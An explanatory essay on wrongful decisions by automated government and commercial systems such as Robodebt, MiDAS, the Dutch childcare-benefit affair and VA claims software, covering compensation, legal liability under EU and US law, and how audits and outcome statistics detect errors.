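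Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff investigated mismatches in welfare recipients' income records themselves, often by contacting employers. Under Robodebt, the government asked recipients to explain the difference and treated anyone who didn't as owing a debt. It collected these debts from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

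In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. Members of the appeals tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases. In Beach's view, the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years. More frequent audits would not have helped much, because the government already had the information it needed to stop.

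The government eventually refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. A royal commission later uncovered documents about what officials had known, which led to a second settlement that the court approved in June 2026. The second settlement totals A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. A company that funded part of the litigation receives A$35 million of the compensation.

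Under the Robodebt settlement, people the government wrongly recovered money from can take a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence. Those who never paid can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone who wants more must document the harm, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

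About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, compared with the 433,000 who received unlawful demands, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who did not register get nothing from it, and any unspent compensation goes back to the government. The scheme administrator expects to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Someone who received a demand in 2015 could wait 13 years for full compensation.

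Taxpayers paid for Robodebt. The government had expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide automatically that claimants had committed fraud. It did so for 23 months, from October 2013 to August 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2023). According to the federal appeals court that described the system's "logic trees," a claimant who did not answer the agency's questionnaire within ten days got a fraud finding by default.

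The state seized wages and tax refunds from people who had done nothing wrong. According to Bridge Michigan (2024), the state later acknowledged that it had automatically added large fines and penalties and that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions before they took effect.

Claimants sued in 2015, but most of those affected could not benefit from the lawsuit. The agency first estimated that the automatic findings had affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). But in 2019, according to Legal News, the state's Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded anyone whose wages the state had taken in 2014.

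That left about 3,000 people, who shared a $20 million settlement that a judge approved in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that they received more than 100% of what the agency had falsely claimed from them. The remedy was generous but slow for these claimants, who make up only about 7% of the agency's first estimate. Some of the rest never had any money taken, and the agency refunded others after reviewing its old cases.

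The state legislature had set aside the $20 million in September 2022, so Michigan's taxpayers bore the cost of the settlement.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and reclaims it if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a model that gave each application a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used nationality as a risk factor.

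A person did look at the riskiest cases, but according to Amnesty International, staff weren't told why a score was high. The authority also applied the law so strictly that a parent who couldn't document a small part of the costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. Staff labelled many parents as fraudsters, often on weak evidence. The risk model helped determine who was harmed, but much of the harm came from rules and decisions that had little to do with software.

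In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families whose payments the authority had stopped three years earlier. A parliamentary inquiry described the wider failure in December 2020. The Dutch human rights institute has since ruled on 31 individual complaints and found racial discrimination in 28, nearly always indirect, according to the finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026).

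By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. This minimum spares most parents from proving exactly how much they lost, but it also makes mistakes about who counts as a victim expensive.

The compensation programme has made errors of both kinds. Staff first gave each application a quick check and later a full review. About 14,740 parents failed the quick check but were recognised as victims in the full review, roughly a third of everyone recognised. The newspaper NRC also found that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents and paid them €30,000 or more each, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

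NRC relied on seven people who had worked closely on the assessments. If they are right, compensation wrongly granted to parents cost at least €600 million, and fewer than 24,000 of the recognised parents were victims. The government will not ask for the money back, so taxpayers bear that loss. Genuine victims were also harmed, because the extra cases delayed their own.

When parents object to a decision, the government has 12 weeks to reply if it consults an advisory committee, and can extend this by six. The committee alone has recently taken 21 weeks on average. Judges have ordered the government 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to parliament.

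The success rate of these objections is as hard to interpret as the one for Medicare Advantage. Staff fully or partly upheld 37% of the objections they decided. But almost half of all completed objections ended without a decision, often because the parent and the government had settled. A parent who objected therefore probably had a better than 37% chance of gaining something.

The whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, all from the general budget. Only about €1.7 billion of that was basic compensation for parents. The rest went on other parts of the programme, including debt relief, extra damages, help from municipalities and a staff of almost 1,900. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget is now approaching €12 billion.

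The government hopes to finish paying parents by the end of 2027. For that to happen, the foundation that handles many claims for extra damages would have to complete at least 675 a month, up from about 300 now, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The number of people with a claim may also grow. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about a November 2026 ruling in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

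## Who is legally responsible

The people harmed by Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch affair sought compensation from the governments that had deployed the systems. Someone with a wrongly denied claim might also want to sue the vendor that built the system or the reviewer who let the denial through. Deployers, vendors and reviewers have different legal duties, most of which concern how a deployer makes decisions, not whether the decisions are correct.

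Deployers have had little success in blaming their software. artificialimpact's *Who's accountable when your AI model is wrong?* recounts two cases. Air Canada's chatbot invented a policy on fares for bereaved passengers, and the airline argued that it was in effect a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger C$812.02. In May 2026 a German appeals court held a clinic responsible for a chatbot that had made up professional credentials for its directors. An agency that blamed its computer for denying a claim would probably do no better, although these cases involved misinforming customers, which is not the same as deciding claims.

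### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. For decisions based on contract or consent, the deployer must at least let people get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result.

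A company could try to avoid Article 22 by producing only a score and leaving the decision to someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied negative information about a woman to a lender, which then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

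The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. On those facts, the EU court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the refusal because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

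As the privacy lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the credit bureau SCHUFA must comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, as must the lender. This duty may not apply to every vendor. SCHUFA produced scores on its own account, but if a vendor only runs a model on an agency's instructions, the agency would normally remain responsible under the GDPR.

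The ruling also doesn't specify how heavily staff can rely on a system's recommendation before Article 22 applies. If an agency's staff confirm 99% of the denials its system recommends, they may be approving them without thought, or the system may be accurate. The agency can't be sure that a staff member's signature takes a decision outside Article 22, and the agreement rate alone won't settle the question.

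If the invented agency were in the EU, it would need a law authorising its automated decisions. According to the court, such a law must give people the right to human intervention and require the deployer to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies. It doesn't have to require a person to read every decision, so sparse review can be lawful. But the right to human intervention helps only people who use it, and in the earlier example 180 of the 200 people wrongly denied each month never appealed. The duty to minimise errors could help them more, since it applies even if nobody complains.

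Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person can claim compensation for financial or other harm. A wrong decision does not necessarily breach the regulation, so the person has to show that the deployer broke it and that the breach caused the harm.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed weakening it as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped this change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 and that talks with the European Parliament come next.

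### Due process and immunity in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. People who challenge automated government decisions often rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. The Court has left open whether first-time applicants have the same protection, though lower courts have often said they do. These rules mostly don't apply to private insurers, so their customers rely on contracts and insurance law.

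Courts decide how much process is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh three factors: what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the current procedure and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. The second factor seems to require an error rate, but the two sides in *Mathews* cited reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted, and the court gave the figures little weight. The same difficulty makes appeals a poor measure of errors in Medicare Advantage.

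Due process guarantees a fair procedure but not a correct result. At the invented agency, everyone who is denied receives a notice and can appeal. If the notice clearly explains the reason, the notice and the appeal may be all the Constitution requires, even for the 200 people the update harms each month. Michigan's claimants had a stronger case because MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud by default.

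Even a successful claimant may get no money, because governments have immunity from many claims. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), Illinois had been too slow to process applications for benefits. The Supreme Court held that a federal court could order the state to follow the rules in future but couldn't make it pay the benefits it had wrongly withheld. Claimants can sometimes sue individual officials for damages, but qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. It is hard to prove that a right was clearly established when no court has ruled on a similar system.

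The federal government has its own protections. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people who had wrongly lost disability benefits and later got them back sought damages from officials for the hardship in between. The Supreme Court refused to allow the claim.

If the invented agency belonged to a US state, a federal court could therefore order it to fix the update, but most claimants would have to seek their back pay through the agency's appeals process or the state courts. State law can offer claimants broader remedies than federal law. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that MiDAS claimants could seek damages for due process violations under the state constitution, and the $20 million settlement followed.

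### The vendor as the employer's agent

The leading US case on vendors concerns hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was turned down every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed him to sue Workday itself for discrimination.

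US discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that a company can be an agent if employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, and that it makes no difference whether a person or a program carries out the function. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination, which would leave nobody liable unless the law also applied to the vendor.

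At that stage of the case, the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, including that Workday's software helped choose candidates and did not merely apply employers' criteria "in a rote way". A vendor that programs an agency's own rules might therefore avoid liability as an agent, while a vendor whose model learned to rank claims would be more exposed to it.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin let most of the newer claims proceed in June 2026, including one that the software treats gaps in work history as a sign of disability.

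More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse the wider class actions that Mobley's side wants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

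Workday's first argument raises a problem for anyone challenging an automated decision. Applicants see only the rejection, so they may be unable to prove that the software affected them unless the employer or vendor kept a record of the score and agrees or is forced to produce it.

The case would help only some benefit claimants, because it depends on the wording of discrimination laws. Those laws might apply if the feature shared by the invented agency's 200 wrongly denied claims were closely tied to race or disability. If the feature were an unusual entry on a form, the claimants would probably have to pursue the agency, which could try to recover its costs from the vendor under their contract.

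Making the vendor liable does not release the deployer. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to cite their use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Divided duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the provider, which is usually the vendor, and the deployer. Most of these duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or lenders use to assess creditworthiness. Under Article 14, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people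 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. Some causes lie in the system's design, which the provider controls, and others lie in the reviewer's circumstances and workplace, which the deployer controls. But Article 14 places the duty to make reviewers aware of the bias on the provider alone. A provider could put a warning on every screen, and the deployer could still give its reviewers two minutes per file. They also doubt that automation bias would be easy to prove in a particular case, because it is often impossible to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

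In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, describes a problem with enforcing Article 14, which requires a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. A regulator can check that the agency appointed and trained someone, but it can't easily observe whether that person would notice a mistake.

The Act doesn't require a person to confirm each result, except in some uses of biometric identification, and it sets no minimum share of decisions to review. The invented agency could therefore argue that its monthly audit of 100 claims and its power to switch the system off together amount to effective oversight. A regulator might reply that a person can't override a result they haven't seen. The Act doesn't clearly settle the point, and enforcement won't clarify it for some time. Bauer notes that the duties for uses such as benefits and credit,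 which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The Act also has limits that the delay does not affect. According to its introductory recitals, software that only executes rules written by people does not count as AI. Systems like Robodebt and MiDAS might so fall outside the Act, but Article 22 of the GDPR covers them if they decide without a person. Regulators can punish a breach of the AI Act, but it gives the affected person no right to damages.

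### Two EU directives on liability

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and Bauer reports that no replacement is planned. Claimants must rely on each country's ordinary liability rules.

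The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

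The directive provides compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, but under its recitals pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself. An unemployed worker who loses six months of benefits because of a faulty update therefore can't use the directive to recover the money from the vendor.

A patient whose illness worsens after software wrongly refuses a treatment has a better chance, because that is a personal injury. So does someone who develops a recognised psychiatric illness after a false debt notice. Both would still need to link the injury to a defect in the software, which would be difficult if the software had correctly applied a bad rule, as Robodebt's did.

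### What a reviewer's signature means

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private disputes, offers an "AI arbitrator" in which a person approves every decision. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the process. Both sides submit documents and check the AI's summary of their arguments. The AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award, which is legally that person's decision.

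The service started with construction disputes that need no witnesses, and both sides must agree to use it. The AAA says that in early tests the service resolved cases 20 to 25% faster and cut costs by at least 35%, so a case still takes most of the time it did before. These savings would be too small for an agency that wants software to process more claims than its staff can read.

The arbitrator who signs an award is responsible for getting the decision right, but US arbitrators are generally immune from damages claims, and courts rarely overturn an award just because it was wrong. If the arbitrator overlooks the AI's mistake, the losing party will usually bear the cost.

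When people review few decisions, most decisions have no reviewer's signature. The invented agency's reviewers checked 500 random claims a month, and their sample included only ten of the 200 errors from the update. If a reviewer missed one of those ten, the agency could name that reviewer, but no reviewer saw the other 190 claims.

The few reviewers who did see an error may get more than their share of blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the passengers. The person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its owner. artificialimpact gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who was behind the wheel while the software drove, but not the company.

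Elish's idea does not excuse every reviewer, since one with enough time, skill and authority can fairly be held responsible for a careless approval. Disciplining a reviewer who lacks any of these does little to prevent the next error.

### Is anyone responsible for an unforeseen error?

Some philosophers think that AI can cause harm for which nobody is morally responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control what it does. A machine that learns can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its user could predict, so it would be unfair to blame either. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could properly bear the blame for a war crime by the machine,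 and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Critics reply that the argument demands too much foresight. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our ordinary practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough for such cases. People can also be responsible for taking a risk even if they did not foresee the exact outcome. The hypothetical agency could have known that updates sometimes introduce faults, even if it could not have known which claims this one would affect. It chose to release the update and to check only 100 claims a month.

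A gap in responsibility is even harder to find in Robodebt and MiDAS, because people wrote the rules those systems followed, and in Australia government lawyers had warned about income averaging before the scheme began. Those failures look more like what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that each can blame someone else.

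### The case for enterprise liability

Under enterprise liability, the law can make an organisation pay without first deciding which person was to blame. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) gives two practical reasons for this. An injured person can usually identify the organisation more easily than the employee who worked with the AI, and the organisation is usually better able to pay. Both reasons are stronger when people review few decisions, because there may be no such employee.

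Countries differ in how readily they hold an organisation liable for harm caused by its staff. In Germany, the organisation is liable only if it was itself at fault, for example because it supervised them badly, but the law presumes fault until the organisation disproves it. French law depends less on whether the organisation was careless, so a French claimant might recover damages for an error that a German organisation could excuse by showing that it had taken proper care.

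Under a fault-based rule, liability depends on what counts as proper care. German courts require measures that are "possible" and "reasonable". Mayrhofer argues that organisations must select, instruct and supervise the people and AI systems they use, and coordinate the work between them. She thinks courts should draw on research from other fields, including studies of automation bias, to decide which measures qualify.

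In the invented agency's case, a court might ask whether auditing 100 claims a month was enough, and whether someone should have checked the first claims after an update. The agency clearly could have audited more claims and made that check. It would be hard to call the check unreasonable, since the alternative was to let 200 people a month go without money they were owed.

Enterprise liability is weakest against governments. Immunity may block the claim, and if it doesn't, taxpayers will fund the compensation, as they did in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands. Injured people are still better off than if they had to find and sue an individual official.

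### Should due process require testing?

*System Errors and Due Process*, a post on the US law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, proposes that due process should require institutions to test for serious errors and correct them. The proposal builds on an argument the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made soon after *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that fair hearings alone could not make a mass system accurate and that agencies also needed quality assurance.

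Testing would help people who never ask for a hearing. It could also expose faults that people who do ask for one can't see because the system's workings are secret. The post describes a program that New York's medical examiner used to interpret mixed DNA samples. Outside experts found serious flaws in it only after a federal judge ordered the release of its code. The office then stopped using it.

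The post also criticises *Herring v. United States* (2009), in which police arrested a man because a database wrongly listed an active warrant. The Supreme Court let his conviction stand, partly because the mistake was not systematic. But the justices could hardly have known whether it was systematic without tests of the database.

Courts would find such a duty hard to apply because, as the post acknowledges, judges mostly handle one case at a time and do not manage systems. They would have to set an acceptable error rate and a test size. If they had applied the Department of Labor's standard for unemployment decisions in the 2010s, they would have found violations about half the time, even though people still did most of the work. Testing can also become a formality, as it did with the veterans' agency's hypertension summaries.

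Legislation seems a better place for the duty than constitutional law, and the post supports legislation if institutions will not act themselves. A statute could set the sample size, require agencies to publish the results and set a deadline for fixing any fault. Courts could still use the results under *Mathews*. A random audit would give them a much better estimate of the risk of error than the reversal rates they had in 1976. The test also requires courts to consider cost, and re-deciding 100 out of 10,000 claims is a modest expense for an agency that has automated the rest.

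## What outcome figures can and cannot reveal

Outcome monitoring takes very little staff time compared with deciding 100 claims afresh every month, because an agency already counts its grants, denials and appeals for other reasons. An analyst can compare this month's grant rate with last month's, or one region's with another's, and track how often appeals succeed. The method is good at detecting sudden changes but poor at detecting errors that don't change the totals.

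### A fall in the grant rate

In the first month after its update, the invented agency's grant rate falls from 62% to 60%. Whether this is more than chance depends on how much the rate usually moves. If the system grants each of *n* claims with probability *p*, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the monthly rate (its typical distance from the average) is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

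With 10,000 claims and a probability of 62%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. The two-point drop is four times as large, so chance alone would almost never produce it.

The agency should decide in advance how large a drop will start an investigation. If the threshold is three standard deviations below normal, or about 60.5%, the agency has an 87% chance of catching the update in the first month and can expect a false alarm roughly once in 60 years. At two standard deviations, or about 61%, the chance of catching it rises to 98%, but a false alarm can be expected every four years or so. Both thresholds compare well with the monthly audit, whose sample includes about two of the new errors. Weekly figures would arrive sooner, but each would cover only a quarter of the claims, so the rate would typically vary by about a full point by chance.

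Seasonal work, recessions and new laws all move a grant rate, so an agency should expect more variation than the formula predicts and measure the usual amount from its own history. After an alarm, somebody still has to read case files to find out which claims have changed and why, because the grant rate alone doesn't show this.

### When the total misleads

Suppose that 60% of the invented agency's claims are plain layoffs and the other 40% are disputes over why the job ended. If the agency grants 80% of the layoff claims and 35% of the disputed ones, its overall grant rate is the usual 62%. The table compares the update with other things that could happen to the agency.

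| What happens | Grant rate | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 62% | 300 |
| The update wrongly denies 200 claims | 60% | 500 |
| Layoffs fall to 56% of claims, with no fault | 60% | 300 |
| The update arrives as layoffs rise to 64% of claims | 62% | 500 |
| The fault has been there since launch | 60%, as always | 500 |
| The update wrongly denies 200 claims and wrongly grants 200 others | 62% | 700 |
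| The update wrongly denies 20 claims | 61.8% | 320 |

A change in the mix of claims can set off a false alarm or hide a real fault. The usual remedy is to track the grant rate separately for each type of claim. If all 200 errors are in disputed claims, the grant rate for those claims falls from 35% to 30%, more than six times what chance would explain, regardless of how many layoff claims arrive that month. This works only if the agency records the feature that has changed, and claims can become harder without changing type.

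*Faster, Better, or Both?* (The Nimitz Group, 2026) summarises an April 2026 House hearing at which Mark Takano, the committee's senior Democrat, cited data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) showing that denial rates had risen. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, replied that grant rates had been fairly stable and that the claims left in the backlog were more complex. Her explanation is plausible, since an agency that clears its easy claims first will later deny a larger share. To test it, the VA would have to compare claims of similar difficulty from before and after the reported rise.

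A fault present since launch causes no drop in the rate, because the rate has always included its effect. The agency could compare the rate with the one from when staff decided the claims, but staff make systematic errors too, and agencies often change their forms or rules when they bring in a new system.

Errors can more than double without changing the grant rate if the added wrongful grants offset the added wrongful denials. A single fault could cause this. For instance, an update that swapped two fields on a form might make some ineligible people look eligible and some eligible people look ineligible. Total spending might also stay level.

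A large change in a small group can also be hard to see in the overall rate. Suppose the 20 claims in the last row all come from fishing crews, who earn a share of the catch and file 40 claims a month. Grants to the crews fall from about 25 a month to 5, but the overall rate falls by only 0.2 points, which is less than half a standard deviation. An analyst who looked at fishing crews separately would notice at once, but few agencies would think to do so beforehand. Checking every possible group would produce false alarms, since with 200 groups and an alarm at two standard deviations, about five groups would set it off each month by chance.

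*Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) reports that a VA worker used this kind of data to find both a fault in an AI tool and a group that it affected badly. The VA expected the tool, which classified disability claims, to save three to five days per decision. The worker analysed 716,000 claims and found that it was slowing them by five days on average and by nine weeks if they were complicated, a much longer delay that the average alone would not have shown.

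He first raised the problem in March 2021. The VA repackaged the tool without changing the underlying classifier and reinstated it, then withdrew it in July because it probably did not reduce waiting times. The department removed him the same month. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true, but in September 2026 a federal appeals court revived his whistleblower case, calling his disclosures detailed and well supported on their face. The data concerned delay, which is easier for a computer to measure than wrongful denials because measuring it does not require knowing whether a decision was right.

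### Gaps between groups and offices

Agencies also compare grant rates between groups or places. Suppose the invented agency grants 66% of claims in one region and 58% in another. The first region has just lost a large factory, so 69% of its claims are layoffs, compared with 51% in the second. Within each type of claim, the system grants the same share in both regions, so the eight-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of claims.

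Equal grant rates can be just as misleading. If a fault wrongly denied 8% of all claims in the factory region, its grant rate would fall to 58% and the gap would disappear. An agency that treated equal grant rates as proof of fairness would miss the fault.

A gap is much stronger evidence of error if the two groups of claims are alike. The two disability judges mentioned earlier, who worked in the same office, granted 89% and 19% of claims. Suppose claims were assigned to them at random and each claim had one right answer. If half the claimants were entitled to benefits, the first judge wrongly granted at least 39 claims in every 100 and the second wrongly denied at least 31. Whatever the true share of entitled claimants, the two judges' error rates add up to at least 70 per 100. The gap therefore proves that there were many errors, but not which judge made them.

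Someone has to examine the cases to learn whether a gap in grant rates reflects errors. The VA's inspector general examined staff decisions on disability claims linked to contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base. According to The Blaze, the Louisville office, which had a team dedicated to these claims, had an error rate of 8%, while rates elsewhere reached 40%. The inspectors could tell that this gap reflected errors because they had compared error rates, not grant rates.

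### Reversal rates over time

An agency can also watch the number of successful appeals, which at the invented agency rises from 12 a month to 28 after the update. A count of 12 typically varies by about 3.5 by chance, so the increase is well beyond normal variation. It would appear even if wrongful grants had offset the wrongful denials in the total, because the people wrongly denied would still appeal. But the figures arrive only after claimants have appealed and someone has ruled on their cases.

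Even large reversal figures are hard to interpret. Veterans filed 685,669 supplemental claims in fiscal 2025, up from 50,102 in 2019, and about half won at least partial relief, according to the law firm CCK Law. Supplemental claims include new evidence, so a grant doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong when the VA made it. The number of claims grew partly because the route was new in 2019 and the 2022 PACT Act extended benefits to many veterans exposed to toxic substances.

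Veterans can also appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and from there to a specialised federal court, which returns about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews. The Board publishes its own accuracy rate. GAO's *Board of Veterans’ Appeals Should Address Gaps in Its Quality Assurance Process* (2023) explains that Board staff check a random sample of draft decisions for types of error that the Board has defined, and track the court's rulings separately. A high accuracy rate and an 80% return rate can both be correct, because the accuracy rate describes all drafts by the Board's own standard, while the court reviews only decisions that a veteran thought worth appealing.

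Medical Xpress (2019) reports a study of cases that the Board randomly chose for an extra review by experienced lawyers before the decision went out. These cases, 5% of the total, were later appealed and returned at rates indistinguishable from the rest. Because the selection was random, a different mix of claims can't explain the result. Either the extra review did not remove the errors that matter to courts, or appeals and returns depend so much on other things that better decisions barely affect their rates.

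### The review of automated survivor benefits

A 2026 review by the VA's inspector general covered a system whose most common faults would not appear in any of these figures. The VA pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died from a condition linked to their service. Since about 2020, software has granted some claims for this benefit with no person involved. It extracts data from the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules written by staff, and produces the decision, the payment and the letter. It does not use a model that learned from past cases. It never denies a claim by itself, and staff handle any claim it can't grant.

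VA OIG examined grants from September 2023 to August 2024 and estimates that about 8,100 were within its scope. Early tests had suggested more errors when high blood pressure was a cause of death, so the inspectors sampled 80 of those cases and 80 of the others. Because the first group had about 1,000 grants before exclusions and the second about 7,500, they gave each case in the second sample more weight when they estimated totals.

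| What the inspectors found | Of 160 sampled grants |
|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 |
| Decision lacked the full written explanation then required | 159 |
| Letter did not state the findings in the survivor's favour | 145 |
| Internal summary listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 |
| Error affected the payment | 9 |

The inspectors concluded from these results that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 grants had a legal or procedural defect, and that at least 2% had a payment error, with improper payments totaling at least $2.7 million. Because the samples contained only nine payment errors, the inspectors reported cautious minimums for the payment figures. Their central estimate was 418 decisions, or about 5%, and $6.7 million, with a 90% range for the money of $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The total combines overpayments and underpayments. In some cases the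 system granted benefits for a death unrelated to military service or did not check that the claimant was eligible. In others it set the wrong start date or left out an extra allowance for surviving spouses who need a caregiver.

The inspectors found that the evidence supported most of the grants, so most of these families received money they were entitled to. They also found that the paperwork was defective, though often in ways that did the families no immediate harm. These two findings are easy to confuse, and the headline of Weston's (2026) public radio report, *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, describes the defects as ruined claims.

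Some of the defects could still matter later. By law, a finding in a claimant's favour, such as that a death was connected to service, binds future decision-makers unless they find a clear and unmistakable error. A survivor who doesn't know about the finding may not think to rely on it. Someone who suspects that a wrong start date made the payment too small needs to know what evidence the system used and when it arrived. The misordered internal summary seems much less serious, so counting it the same as a missing finding exaggerates the harm.

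A monthly grant rate would have revealed almost none of these errors. The letters had the same omissions every month, so there was no change to notice, and people who receive benefits seldom appeal. The usual performance measures looked excellent. Pending survivor claims fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* (2026). The inspectors reviewed 20 more automated decisions from September and October 2025, during that decline, and found similar errors.

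The agency checked automated decisions with a checklist that dealt mainly with the result. Reviewers asked whether the system had misread data, broken its own rules or granted a claim it should not have. They did not assess everything the law requires in a letter. The checklist for claims that staff decided covered the summary of evidence and other legal requirements. A reviewer could therefore correctly complete the automated-decision checklist for all 160 grants and still miss the most common defect.

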